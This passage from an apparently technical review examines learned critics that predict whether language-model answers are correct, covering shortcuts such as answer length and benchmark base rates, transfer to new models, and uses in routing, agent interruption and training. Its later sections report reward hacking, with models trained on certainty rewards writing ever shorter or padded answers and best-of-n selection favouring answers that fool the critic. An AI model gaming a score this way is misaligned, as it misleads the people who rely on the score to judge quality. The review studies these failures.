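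But length remained useful under the judge model. When the prompts included examples of short answers, the length of Mistral's answer had an average AUROC of 0.693, higher than perplexity at 0.635 and not far below semantic entropy at 0.732. This conflicts with the results of Santilli and colleagues, who rank length last. One possible reason is that *The Illusion of Progress* counts refusals as hallucinations, and a refusal is usually longer than a two-word answer. The difference in prompts could also matter.

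A judge model can't fix an incomplete answer key either, because it compares the answer with the same reference. Seo and colleagues mention a question about Daniel Bernoulli's field whose only accepted answer is physics. Bernoulli was also a mathematician, so "mathematics" is correct but is labeled incorrect. If a dataset has many such questions, a critic can learn to predict wrong answers to questions about a person's field, even though the errors are in the answer key.

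### Length inside other features

A critic can use length without receiving it as an input, because any sum over tokens, such as total entropy, tends to grow with length. A trace of 1,000 tokens with a mean entropy of 0.5 has a total of 500, while one of 2,000 tokens with a mean of 0.3 has a total of 600. The second looks more uncertain by total entropy, even though its average uncertainty per token is lower.

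In *Complexity-aware fine-tuning*, Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues (2025) trained logistic regressions to predict whether a reasoning model's answers were correct. Their accuracy was 0.721 using total entropy over the reasoning, 0.717 using the number of reasoning tokens, and 0.731 using both. Most of total entropy's predictive power could therefore have come from the length of the reasoning.

These accuracies are also hard to interpret because the paper does not give the share of answers that were correct. If it was 72%, a classifier that always predicted "correct" would have done as well. Using the mean entropy alongside the token count would have separated the two kinds of information more clearly.

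Internal measures can also correlate with answer length. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Eigenscore, which measures how much the hidden states of several sampled answers vary, had a correlation with length of 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Perplexity's correlation with length was 0.84 for Llama but −0.42 for Mistral. A critic that learned to use perplexity on one of these models could have learned a relationship with length that is wrong for the other.

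### When length is real evidence

Answer length can predict correctness even without a grading artefact, because a longer answer may contain more statements that could be wrong. If each statement has an independent 5% chance of error, an answer with five statements has a 23% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with 20 has a 64% chance.

Answers about chest X-rays seem to fit this. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a classifier that used only response length had an AUROC of 0.843 for detecting hallucinations. Adding stated confidence, question type and case category raised it only to 0.858. About 97% of the longest fifth of responses contained a hallucination, compared with 35% of the second-shortest fifth. On targeted questions, whose answers are all short, length had an AUROC of 0.449. So a radiologist can use length to judge that a long report probably contains an error, but not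 to locate the error.

Reasoning traces are a harder case because only the final answer is graded. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* that a model writes more when it is uncertain, so a long trace is evidence against its answer. Across six reasoning models and ten datasets, trace length predicted errors about as well as the models' stated confidence, within two or three points of AUROC on average. Adding the two signals usually predicted errors better than either one alone.

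Their explanation is based on "forking tokens", words such as "maybe" and "wait" where the next-token distribution tends to have high entropy and the text could continue in several ways. For OpenThinker2-32B, counting occurrences of the 50 tokens with the highest average entropy gave a mean AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.728 for trace length and 0.744 for the probability of the sequence. The median rank correlation between this count and trace length was above 0.8 for the reasoning models shown. Length may therefore be a rough measure of how many forking tokens a trace contains.

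Devic and colleagues also tested two less interesting explanations. One is that GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, directly teaches models to make wrong answers long. GRPO divides the reward or penalty for a response by the response's length, so a wrong response gets a smaller penalty per token if it is longer. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and with a variant that omits this division. Over ten datasets, the mean AUROC of trace length was 0.558 before training, 0.585 after GRPO and 0.591 after the variant. The division therefore isn't necessary for the effect, although both increases are small, at about 0.03.

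The other explanation is question difficulty. The researchers took 10,000 mathematical problems that GPT-4o had sorted by difficulty, and found that trace length still predicted correctness better than chance within each level. Differences between the levels therefore can't fully explain the result. But GPT-4o's ratings are only a rough guide to what OpenThinker2 finds hard, so two problems with the same rating can differ a great deal in difficulty for that model, and the harder one will tend to produce both longer traces and more errors.

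*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) gives the difficulty explanation more support. On MATH-500, length had an AUROC of 0.838 to 0.929 across eight models. The grader required an exact match with the reference, so a grader's dislike of wordy answers can't explain these figures. The average was 0.872 for models with reasoning training and 0.878 for models without it, although the researchers had predicted a stronger effect in reasoning models. They attribute the high values to MATH-500, where length varies a lot and follows difficulty. Devic and colleagues found that length became useful only after reasoning training, but they used knowledge tests and multiple-choice questions, where models without such training write answers of similar length.

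To test whether length reflects only the difficulty of the question or also something about the attempt, we need to compare finished attempts by one model at the same question, using a grader that isn't sensitive to length. If shorter attempts are still more often right, length carries information about the attempt itself. The closest result comes from Li and colleagues' value-network study of mathematical problems, where ranking attempts at the same problem from shortest to longest gave an AUROC of only 0.583, far below 0.84. The models and problems differ, so the gap is not an exact measure of difficulty's effect, but difficulty probably explains most of why length predicts correctness in mathematics, leaving a weak signal about the individual attempt.

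Even that signal could disappear if a developer trains the model to be brief or a user asks for more detail, because either changes the length of its answers without necessarily changing how many are right.

### Dataset identity

Datasets differ in how often the model is right, and these differences can account for most of a critic's AUROC when the datasets are pooled. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in RAGTruth, a benchmark of model responses based on supplied material. Its three tasks are turning structured data into text, answering questions and writing summaries. The table shows results on LLaMA-2 7B for ReDeEP, a detector that uses the model's internal activations to estimate whether the model relied on the supplied material or on its memory.

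| Task | Share of responses with hallucinations | ReDeEP, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Data to text | 86% | 0.395 |
| Question answering | 52% | 0.636 |
| Summaries | 46% | 0.577 |
| All three pooled | | 0.732 |

ReDeEP's AUROC is higher on the pooled tasks than on any single task, and on the data-to-text task it ranks responses worse than guessing. Its pooled score comes largely from distinguishing one task from another. Dubanowska and colleagues showed this with a rule that labels every data-to-text response a hallucination and every other response free of hallucination. The rule had an AUROC of 0.712, while published detectors, including two versions of ReDeEP, had between 0.70 and 0.75.

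A detector based on hidden states can easily identify which task a prompt belongs to. The data-to-text prompts are in JSON, a format for structured data, and a linear probe on the model's last layer identified them without error. The researchers don't blame the benchmark, because its creators reported each task separately.

Pinocchio's results need the same scrutiny. Hayes and colleagues report that its AUROC falls from 0.863 to 0.813 when the prompt names neither the benchmark nor the target model. Removing only the target model's name lowers it to 0.850, so the benchmark's name seems to matter more.

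The drop of 0.05 probably understates how much Pinocchio depends on knowing the benchmark. The question alone usually reveals the benchmark, since a grid puzzle from ARC-AGI looks nothing like a chemistry question. Hayes and colleagues list the accuracy and number of answers for each of the 20 benchmarks, which allows a better estimate. Accuracy ranges from 17% on HLE, a set of expert-level questions, to 88% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images. Using each benchmark's accuracy as the score for all its answers would give an AUROC of about 0.75.

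This is a little generous, because it uses the accuracy on the test answers themselves. Still, 0.75 is well above 0.649, the best result among the baselines that covered the full test set. None of those baselines received the benchmark's name, so much of Pinocchio's lead over them could come from base rates. Base rates have so much influence because about 96% of the pairs behind the pooled AUROC compare answers from different benchmarks.

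Pinocchio also does more than recognise benchmarks. Its average AUROC within benchmarks is 0.793, whereas a score based only on base rates would get exactly 0.5. Some of that difference could come from telling easy questions from hard ones, but Pinocchio ranks different models' answers to the same question better than chance, so difficulty isn't the whole explanation.

If a model gets 17% of HLE questions right, that base rate makes a low score a sensible starting point for any answer to one. But on the two HLE benchmarks, between 50% and 63% of the correct answers received a score below 0.2. A system that discarded answers with such low scores would lose at least half of the model's correct answers to its hardest questions.

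Seo and colleagues describe finer versions of the same shortcut. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on ParaRel, a set of factual questions, was close to either 0 or 1 in many domains, so a critic could predict correctness well by identifying the domain. The form of the question also helps a critic, because a model that guesses will be right half the time on a question with two options and almost never on an open-ended one.

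Model identity is the same kind of shortcut when a critic judges several target models, and the critic can infer from length which model wrote an answer even when the prompt doesn't name it. In *HalluCXR*, the shortest fifth of responses had a hallucination rate of 59%, higher than the next fifth, because it included many short outputs from one weak model, BiomedCLIP.

### Blanking the question and swapping the answer

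Removing part of a critic's input shows whether the critic needs it. Pinocchio's AUROC was still 0.805 without the question and 0.795 with "[QUESTION REDACTED]" in its place.

Base rates could explain most of this. The benchmark's name stayed in the prompt and gives about 0.75 by itself, so the answer and the model's name may have added only about 0.05. Hayes and colleagues also did not retrain the critic without questions, and the unfamiliar empty field in the prompt could have lowered the result. A clearer experiment would remove the question and both names, and a second would remove only the answer. If a critic performs almost as well without the answer, it is mostly estimating difficulty and base rates.

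Swapping answers between models is a stronger test because the prompt stays complete. A critic that used only the question, the benchmark or the model's name would score 0.5 on this test, and Pinocchio scored 0.705.

The swapped answers still differ in style, so a stricter test would change only the fact that decides the grade. For the question about *Frankenstein*, a researcher could replace "Mary" with "Percy" and leave the rest of the answer unchanged. If the score barely changes, the critic isn't using the name. If the score drops, the critic either has learned who wrote the novel or is reacting to a name that is unusual in that sentence. A second edit with an equally familiar wrong name could help distinguish these explanations.

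### Hedges and polish

Words such as "maybe" and "I think" are an obvious cue for a critic that reads text. Hayes and colleagues removed these words from Pinocchio's test answers, and added them in a separate test. Each change altered the AUROC by less than 0.02.

This result shows that hedges are not Pinocchio's main source of information, but it doesn't show how sensitive the scores are to hedges. If a hedge lowered every answer's score by the same amount, the AUROC would stay the same. Removing hedges also has little effect if few answers contain any. A harder test would add hedges only to right answers and remove them from wrong ones. A critic that relied on tone would then start to rank wrong answers above right ones.

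Hedges in a reasoning trace mark places where the reasoning could have gone another way, and they aren't there to impress a reader, so a critic that relies on them isn't necessarily taking a shortcut. Hedges in a final answer may just be a polite habit. Devic and colleagues found that on TriviaQA, the number of times OpenThinker2-32B wrote "maybe" predicted whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.814, slightly higher than trace length. They picked the best of 50 tokens for each dataset after seeing the results, so the figure is somewhat inflated.

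Pinocchio's worst mistakes suggest that its scores depend more on polish than on explicit hedging. Among 1,953 test answers, it gave 48 wrong ones a score above 0.9 and 68 right ones a score below 0.1. The overrated answers were concentrated in benchmarks with images, where a fluent description can be plausible without matching the picture. Many of the underrated answers were very short or unusually formatted. This pattern comes from looking through the errors, and Hayes and colleagues do not conclude that brevity caused the low scores.

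### Refusals and cut-off traces

Many studies count refusals, empty responses and traces that ran out of tokens as incorrect. This is reasonable for measuring how often a model succeeds, but it gives a critic some wrong answers that anyone could recognise without knowing the subject.

Let *s* be the share of incorrect labels that belong to such responses, and suppose the critic ranks all of them below every correct answer. If its AUROC on the remaining responses is *A*, then

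AUROC = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *A*

If a third of the answers labelled incorrect are refusals, a critic that recognises refusals but can't otherwise tell correct answers from incorrect ones has an AUROC of 0.67. If the critic also has an AUROC of 0.70 on real answers, its AUROC with refusals included is 0.80. Hayes and colleagues don't report how many of Pinocchio's incorrect labels came from refusals and empty responses, so how much this affects their results is unclear.

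A refusal contains no false claim, and the user can already see that the model didn't answer. If a critic learns to treat refusals as errors and a developer uses its score as a reward, the model gets the same reward for admitting ignorance as for inventing an answer, or a lower one if the invention is convincing.

Cut-off traces also link length to correctness artificially. Every trace that hits a limit of 5,000 tokens is exactly 5,000 tokens long and usually has no final answer, so a length threshold finds them all. Exact-match grading doesn't prevent this, because a missing answer can't match the reference. Goncharov and colleagues used a limit of 5,000 tokens and don't explain how they labelled the traces that reached it, which is another reason to put little weight on their figure for length. Unfinished attempts also raised the value network's results in the study by Li and colleagues.

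The researcher also chooses the token limit. With a higher limit, some of these traces would reach a right answer, but a critic trained under the old limit would still treat their length as a sign of failure.

### Negation and the wording of the prompt

Critics that use hidden states can also learn shortcuts from wording. Some researchers have trained probes on true and false statements to look for a direction in the hidden states that represents truth. Dubanowska and colleagues cite Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that the accuracy of one such probe, SAPLMA, dropped to chance when the test statements contained negations. The probe seemed to have learned something closer to "true and contains no negation", a rule that works on a training set without negated sentences.

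Contrast-Consistent Search, another method, is meant to avoid this by training without labels on statements paired with their negations. It searches for a direction that gives the two statements in each pair opposite values, as a representation of truth should. But a direction that only detects negation also meets this requirement. It gives "Paris is the capital of France" one value and "Paris is not the capital of France" the other, and does the same for false statements about Rome and their negations. The resulting probe turned out to identify negated sentences.

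*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found a shortcut in the instructions given to the model. In one of its datasets, the model wrote true responses under its ordinary instructions and false ones while playing a character with false beliefs. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.98, but the instructions alone would have separated the two groups perfectly.

The researchers then placed true and false responses after the same role-play instructions. The true responses were now less probable than the false ones and disobeyed the instructions. Some earlier probes failed in this setting, which suggests they had been detecting probable or obedient text instead of truth. A new probe, trained on data that separated truth from these other properties, did much better, so the earlier failures came at least partly from the training data.

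### Checks on a critic

One simple way to check whether a critic relies on answer length is to compute the AUROC separately for answers of similar length. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), a critic based on hidden states had an AUROC between 0.955 and 0.980 in each of four length groups, so it can't have relied mainly on the difference between short and long answers. But the longest group ranged from 174 to 854 characters, so length could still have mattered within it. For the longest tenth of answers, the AUROC was 0.865 ± 0.080, based on only 31 examples.

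The other check measures how strongly the score correlates with answer length among answers with the same label. *The First Token Knows* (2026) applied it to a confidence score based on the first token of the answer. For Llama on PopQA, a set of factual questions, the correlation shrank from −0.16 to −0.02 after the researchers controlled for correctness. On TriviaQA it shrank only from −0.23 to −0.18, so the score was still somewhat sensitive to length.

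Seo and colleagues propose a more general measure, which is the full method's performance minus that of a predictor given only information about the question. By this reasoning, the best version of ReDeEP gains about 0.03 over knowing the task, and Pinocchio gains about 0.11 over knowing the benchmark. Subtraction treats the contributions of the two sources as additive, which is rarely true of AUROC. If question information alone gives 0.90, even a perfect detector can gain only 0.10. A difference close to zero is a useful warning, but a comparison within one benchmark or one question is easier to interpret.

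The checks below cover the shortcuts in this section. Each removes some explanations for a high AUROC and leaves others.

| Check | What a good result rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the critic with length alone and with benchmark accuracy alone | The critic is no better than a trivial rule | It may combine several trivial rules |
| Have people regrade a sample of short and long answers | The grader's own bias produced the result | Errors in the reference answers, if the people rely on them |
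| Compute AUROC within each benchmark and target model | Differences in base rates | Difficulty and topic within a benchmark |
| Compute AUROC within narrow bands of length | Differences between short and long answers | Length within a band, and other features of style |
| Leave out refusals, empty responses and cut-off traces | Easy detection of responses with no answer | All shortcuts in complete answers |
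| Remove the answer and keep the rest of the input | The question and names alone explain the score, if AUROC drops sharply | Which part of the answer the critic uses |
| Swap in other models' answers to the same question | Reliance on the question, benchmark or model name | Length, layout and the style of stronger models |
| Add hedges to right answers only, or pad them with repetition | Reliance on tone or length | Subtler features of style |
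| Change one decisive fact, or negate the statement | Indifference to what the answer claims | Reliance on how familiar the claim sounds |
| Compare several finished answers from one model to one question | Difficulty, base rates and model identity | Length and style that vary between attempts |

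## Critics on new questions, new models and in use

A critic that does well on held-out answers from its own data can still fail in use. Users may ask other kinds of questions, or the provider may replace the target model, and either change can weaken the link between the critic's score and correctness. The score may also control what the system does next, for example by making an agent undo its last step. The system can then perform worse even if the score is as accurate as before.

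### New questions

*Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (Nguyen, 2026) compared mean log-probability with a trained router, which decides whether a small model should answer a question or pass it to a larger one. The router was a logistic regression on an embedding of the question (a vector that represents its meaning). It was trained on 1,000 graded questions per model from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options. Averaged over three models with seven or eight billion parameters, the router's AUROC fell from 0.662 on new MMLU-Pro questions to 0.546 on TriviaQA, while the AUROC of log-probability rose from 0.681 to 0.782.

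Nguyen concludes that supervised baselines are often not worth training, but this router did not take the answer as input. It could only learn which kinds of MMLU-Pro question were hard, which was almost no help on trivia questions. A critic that uses features of the answer might have done better.

Log-probability is a fixed formula with no training data to overfit, but how well it predicts correctness also depends on the questions. Hayes and colleagues tested it on 700 hard questions from seven benchmarks, using Llama-3.1-8B, one of Nguyen's three models. Its AUROC was 0.413, below the chance level of 0.5, compared with 0.800 on TriviaQA and 0.650 on MMLU-Pro in Nguyen's tests. Llama's accuracy on the seven benchmarks ranged from 2% to 53%, so differences between benchmarks may partly explain the below-chance result.

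Detectors based on hidden states have done badly on new datasets. Dubanowska and colleagues trained or tuned several on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, with LLaMA-2 7B as the target model.

| Detector | AUROC on RAGTruth | AUROC on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.795 | 0.514 |
| Random forest | 0.699 | 0.503 |
| Classifier on sparse-autoencoder components | 0.711 | 0.485 |
| SAPLMA | 0.749 | 0.552 |
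| ReDeEP | 0.732 | 0.516 |

The drop is smaller than it looks, because the RAGTruth figures pool three tasks that a detector can distinguish. Within single tasks, the logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.69. Even so, it had almost no predictive power on SQuAD. Tuning a few settings for one dataset can also make a detector perform poorly on another. On the Dolly dataset, ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.622 with settings chosen for Dolly and 0.501 with settings chosen for RAGTruth.

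Pinocchio did almost as well on benchmarks left out of its training as on the others, but most of the omitted benchmarks had close relatives in the training data. Hayes and colleagues trained it four times, each time leaving out five of the 20 benchmarks. The AUROC averaged 0.875 on the omitted benchmarks and 0.877 on the others. The run without MathVista and MathVision, for example, still included MathVerse and OmniMath.

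When the researchers left out whole domains, ranking got worse and the pooled ECE was 0.271. The same kind of critic can therefore do worse when new questions are further from the old ones. But a critic can still do better than chance on a distant task. Pinocchio had an AUROC of 0.736 when predicting whether generated images matched their prompts, a task it had never trained on.

### Features tied to how the model solves a task

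A probe may pick up information in the hidden states that plays no part in producing the answer. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses only the parts of those states that affect the answer.

One of their tasks asks whether an item's price is between two limits. The researchers first locate the part of Llama-3-8B's hidden state that holds the result of comparing the price with a limit. To judge a new question, they use a method they call counterfactual simulation, copying this part into the model's runs on other questions that it answered correctly. If those answers change as the comparison predicts, the model probably used its normal method on the new question too, and the critic predicts a correct answer. The table shows the AUROC before and after they changed the currency symbol in the question.

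| Method | Usual prompts | Changed currency |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Probe on the located part | 0.955 | 0.693 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

A probe trained on the relevant part of the hidden state lost most of its advantage. Counterfactual simulation, which tests whether that part still performs its function, was much more robust. Across ten altered versions of five tasks, it did best on eight and improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods.

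However, these alterations, such as typos, reworded prompts or a different language, left the task unchanged. Going from an exam to trivia is a far larger change. The method also requires researchers to know how the model solves the task. On MMLU, where they know little about how it does so, simulation had an AUROC of 0.785 on the usual prompts, compared with 0.810 for token confidence.

These studies differ in the features they used, the variety of their training data, and how similar the new questions were to the training questions, so comparing their results can't show which of these matters most.

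### Estimating accuracy on a whole domain

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, varied the training data in a single setting. Their aim was to estimate how often a model is right on a group of questions without grading any of them. They average the critic's predictions:

estimated accuracy = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*qᵢ*, *aᵢ*)

For this use, a critic must be well calibrated on each domain but hardly needs to rank answers within it. It would work perfectly if it gave every answer in a domain the same score, equal to the fraction of that domain's answers that are correct.

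The researchers tested nine models with 3 to 20 billion parameters on ten benchmarks in mathematics and science. Their critics used statistics of the entropy over the top 20 tokens. In the main test, a random forest learned from GSM8K, which is easy, and OlympiadBench, which is very hard, and then estimated accuracy on the other eight benchmarks. These are four of the nine models:

| Target model | Mean error of the estimate | Rank correlation with true accuracy |
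|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.07 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.15 | 0.90 |

For Phi-3.5-mini, the accuracy estimates rank all eight benchmarks correctly. For GPT-OSS-20B, the estimates are typically off by 15 percentage points, but their rank correlation is high, so they can still be used to choose which subjects to check first.

The choice of training benchmarks mattered much more than the design of the critic. The median error was between 0.20 and 0.27 with a single training benchmark, depending on the target model, and between 0.06 and 0.16 with four. Changing the type of classifier or the set of features shifted the median error by at most 0.04. Adding benchmarks usually adds examples too, but variety seems to matter in itself, because pairing an easy benchmark with a hard one gave smaller errors than pairing two of medium difficulty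 for all nine models. Training only on easy or only on hard questions gives the critic few examples of failures or successes, respectively.

Answer length may explain part of the critic's success. A simple rescaling of the total log-probability, which grows in magnitude with the length of the answer, had a median error of 0.10, not much worse than the random forest's 0.08. Answers could have at most 2,048 tokens, so many of the wrong ones may have reached the limit before they were finished. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro compared their critic with nine other scores, none of which was length. They do warn that an instruction to write shorter solutions can change the entropy without changing the model's ability. A team that edited its prompt this way might see estimated accuracy rise when actual accuracy had not.

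### New target models

Hayes and colleagues also applied Pinocchio to thirteen models that had supplied none of its training data. Its AUROC averaged 0.814 for these models, compared with 0.862 for the models that had supplied the data. Across the thirteen, it ranged from 0.783 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.863 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was 0.804 for GPT-6 Astra, which came out after Pinocchio was trained.

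Part of what a critic learns carries over easily to new models, because questions that are hard for one model are often hard for others. A version of Nguyen's router trained on Qwen's results had an AUROC of 0.663 to 0.675 on the MMLU-Pro results of Llama and Mistral, about as good as routers trained on those models. The same router was close to guessing on trivia, so it transferred much better to new models than to new questions.

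Pinocchio can rely on the difficulty of familiar benchmarks in the same way. On the 700 hard questions, its AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.811 with all seven benchmarks pooled, but averaged about 0.75 when calculated separately for each benchmark. Some of the per-benchmark figures are very uncertain, since Llama got only two of 100 SimpleQA questions right.

Pinocchio's performance on unseen models depended heavily on which models supplied its training responses. When trained on four strong models alone, it averaged 0.649 on eleven unseen models. Adding responses from the weaker GPT-5-mini raised this to 0.778, and adding GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 raised it to 0.814. The extra data probably explains only a little of the first increase, because GPT-5-mini supplies less than a fifth of the responses from those five models. Strong and weak models make different kinds of mistakes, so a critic trained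 only on strong models may fail to detect the mistakes of weak ones.

Critics also seem to do better on a new model's responses when their training data includes a related model. In a test with three source models, leaving GPT-5-mini out of the training data but keeping its relative GPT-5.2 lowered the AUROC on GPT-5-mini's responses by only 0.001. Leaving out Qwen3.5, which had no relative among the other two, lowered the AUROC on its responses by 0.088.

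Pinocchio's probabilities worsened more than its rankings. On four open models, its AUROC was still 0.810, but its ECE was 0.259. The researchers then recalibrated its scores separately with each of 25 random samples of 100 graded answers. They used the same procedure on the omitted domains, also with about 100 labels.

| Change | ECE before | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
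| Four new target models | 0.259 | 0.076 | 0.058 |
| New domains | 0.271 | 0.050 | 0.080 |

Platt scaling needs so few labels because it fits only two numbers, but some uncertainty remains. If a model is right about half the time, an estimate of its accuracy from 100 answers has a standard error of five percentage points. Neither method recovered the ranking that Pinocchio lost on new domains. Recovering it would take further training. The labels must also come from the new model and the new kind of question, so a team needs new labels after each major change.

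### Routing and sampling

A mild use of a score is to decide how much computation each question gets. Nguyen ranked MMLU-Pro questions by a small model's log-probability and passed those with the lowest values to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The small models averaged 35.8% accuracy, and Claude was 78.7% accurate. The last column below, calculated from those two figures, gives the accuracy expected from passing on the same number of questions at random.

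| Questions passed on | Accuracy, least certain first | Accuracy, random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45.3% | 44.4% |
| 40% | 55.8% | 53.0% |
| 60% | 65.1% | 61.5% |
| 80% | 74.1% | 70.1% |

Most of the improvement comes from using a better model more often. A score with an AUROC of about 0.68 adds one to four points.

Zhou and colleagues used certainty to decide how many answers to sample. Their method samples until 32 answers have an average logit gap over their first 1,000 tokens that passes a threshold, or until it has 256 answers in total. It stops after about 40 answers if 80% of them pass, but goes on to 256 if only 10% do. It then takes a vote over all the answers, giving more weight to those with higher certainty over their last 500 tokens.

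| Method | Accuracy | Token cost |
|---|---|---|
| 256 answers, equal votes | 78.71% | 100% |
| 256 answers, weighted votes | 79.71% | 100% |
| Variable number, equal votes | 78.44% | 17.6% |
| Variable number, weighted votes | 79.54% | 17.6% |

Varying the number of answers saves computation, and weighting them slightly improves accuracy, as the earlier results on early and late tokens would suggest. But for Gemma 4-26B, the full method scored 90.86%, compared with 91.39% for equal votes over 256 answers.

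A baseline of 256 answers also makes the saving look larger, because extra votes usually stop helping well before that. Sampling about 45 answers to every question would take roughly as much compute as the new method and be a more demanding baseline.

### When a critic interrupts an agent

Interrupting a run is riskier than sampling more answers, because it can spoil an attempt that was going well. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) studied agents, language models that work through a task in several steps, for example by searching the web. After each step, a critic with 0.6 billion parameters predicted the chance that the run would fail, with an AUROC of 0.94. If that chance was above 60%, the system either undid the step and let the agent retry or added a warning to the agent's context.

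The table compares each agent alone with the best of four versions of the intervention. ALFWorld is a simulation of household tasks.

| Agent | HotpotQA, alone | HotpotQA, with critic | ALFWorld, alone | ALFWorld, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 16.1% | 16.6% |

Simple arithmetic explains how a critic that ranks so well can do this much harm. Let *p* be the share of tasks the agent fails without help, *r* the share of those failures that the intervention repairs, and *d* the share of successes that it breaks. Then

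change in success rate = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

and the intervention helps only if *p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*).

In a pilot with Qwen on ALFWorld, the failure rate without intervention (*p*) was about 0.89. The intervention repaired 12% of failures (*r* = 0.12) and broke 56% of successes (*d* = 0.56). Out of 1,000 tasks, it would repair about 107 of the 890 failures and break about 62 of the 110 successes, for a net gain of 45 successes. At these values of *r* and *d*, the intervention helps overall only when more than 82% of tasks would otherwise fail.

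MiniMax, by contrast, succeeds on 64 of every 100 HotpotQA tasks. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that intervening only on runs that would have failed would raise its success rate to 68%, so the intervention repairs about four tasks in 100. The net loss of 25.5 points implies that the intervention also causes failures in about 29 or 30 tasks in 100 that would have succeeded without it.

The researchers go too far in calling the critic's accuracy a secondary factor. By definition, a broken success follows an intervention on a run that didn't need one, so a perfect critic would break none. On HotpotQA, it would gain 4.0 to 7.7 points. These rates also include some luck, because an agent that succeeds on a task once may fail the next time without an intervention.

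A high AUROC did not make intervention safe. In one test, Qwen succeeded on 51% of HotpotQA tasks when the critic decided when to intervene and 49% with equally frequent random interventions, so the critic's timing was hardly better than chance. This is surprising because the critic's AUROC on Qwen's steps was 0.98. But its test set contained only 21 tasks, each with many steps, so the critic may mostly have recognised which tasks were hard.

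Nearly all the harm came from interventions at the first two steps, on runs that would have succeeded at once. The agent often dropped a correct answer, started an unnecessary search and triggered more interventions. Waiting until after the fifth step reduced the loss for Qwen, but its success rate was still only 53%, compared with 57% without interventions. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks to estimate *p*, *r* and *d* before deployment. They also suggest letting the agent finish twice and choosing the better run. With perfect choices, which no real critic makes, this would gain 6.7 to 11.0 points on HotpotQA.

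*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a study of coding agents, recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure. It also recommends comparing actions over the same number of attempts, since a retry may succeed only because the agent got another chance.

Stopping a run that seems likely to fail, to save money, is easier than rescuing it. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a system that restarts unpromising runs and uses 14.6% to 20.4% fewer tokens, while wrongly flagging 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. The system's training data included successful and failed runs of the same task, so that it would learn more than which tasks are hard.

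### Selecting and training against the score

Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers also tends to pick out the critic's mistakes. Suppose a model gives a right answer half the time, and the critic scores it 0.8. Another 49% of answers are wrong and score 0.2, but 1% are wrong in a way that fools the critic and score 0.95. The within-question AUROC is 0.98. If the system samples *n* answers and keeps the best, it is right with probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ:

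| Answers sampled | Chance that the chosen answer is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 300 | 5% |

Selection helps at first, but fails as the number of candidates grows and the rare misleading answers become almost certain to appear among them. Real critics give a range of scores, so the decline would be more gradual. Hayes and colleagues tried only mild selection, using Pinocchio's score to choose among three models' answers. They reported an accuracy of 67.4%, up 5.4% on the best single model.

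Training against a score is a stronger form of selection, because the model learns to produce whatever scores well. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning that uses no graded answers and instead rewards a model for its own certainty or for agreement among its sampled answers. With every method they tested, the model improved at first and later collapsed.

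They explain the early gains as sharpening, in which training makes the model give its most common answers even more often. Suppose a model gives one answer to each question 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and exactly one of the two is right. If the more common answer is right on 70% of questions, always giving it raises accuracy from 54% to 70%. If it is right on only 40% of questions, always giving it lowers accuracy from 48% to 40%. Using certainty as a reward therefore works only when the model's initial confidence already correlates with correctness.

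Because the formulas depend on answer length, a model can also raise its score without improving its answers. It can raise the product of its token probabilities by writing less, or its mean log-probability by padding the answer with predictable text. He and colleagues observed both failures, with some models writing ever shorter answers and others repeating themselves. Training on a small set of questions from one domain avoided collapse, as did rewards from a separate check of the answer, although the evidence for these rewards is preliminary.

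Other studies found similar problems. *Know When to Explore* (2025) found that rewarding certainty encouraged extreme log-probabilities, and limited this by rescaling certainty within each group of answers to the same question. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) rewarded a three-billion-parameter model for the accuracy of its stated confidence. With one version of the reward, the model stopped making educated guesses and its stated confidence settled at about 70 for most answers.

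There is less evidence about training against learned critics, and some of it is encouraging. In *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (2026), a model that answers questions about satellite and aerial images was trained to revise its answers, with a hallucination detector as part of the reward. The share of revisions that made an answer more correct rose from about 30% to about 60%, so the model was not only learning to get better scores from the detector. The reward also included a term for preserving answers, which may have made it harder to game.

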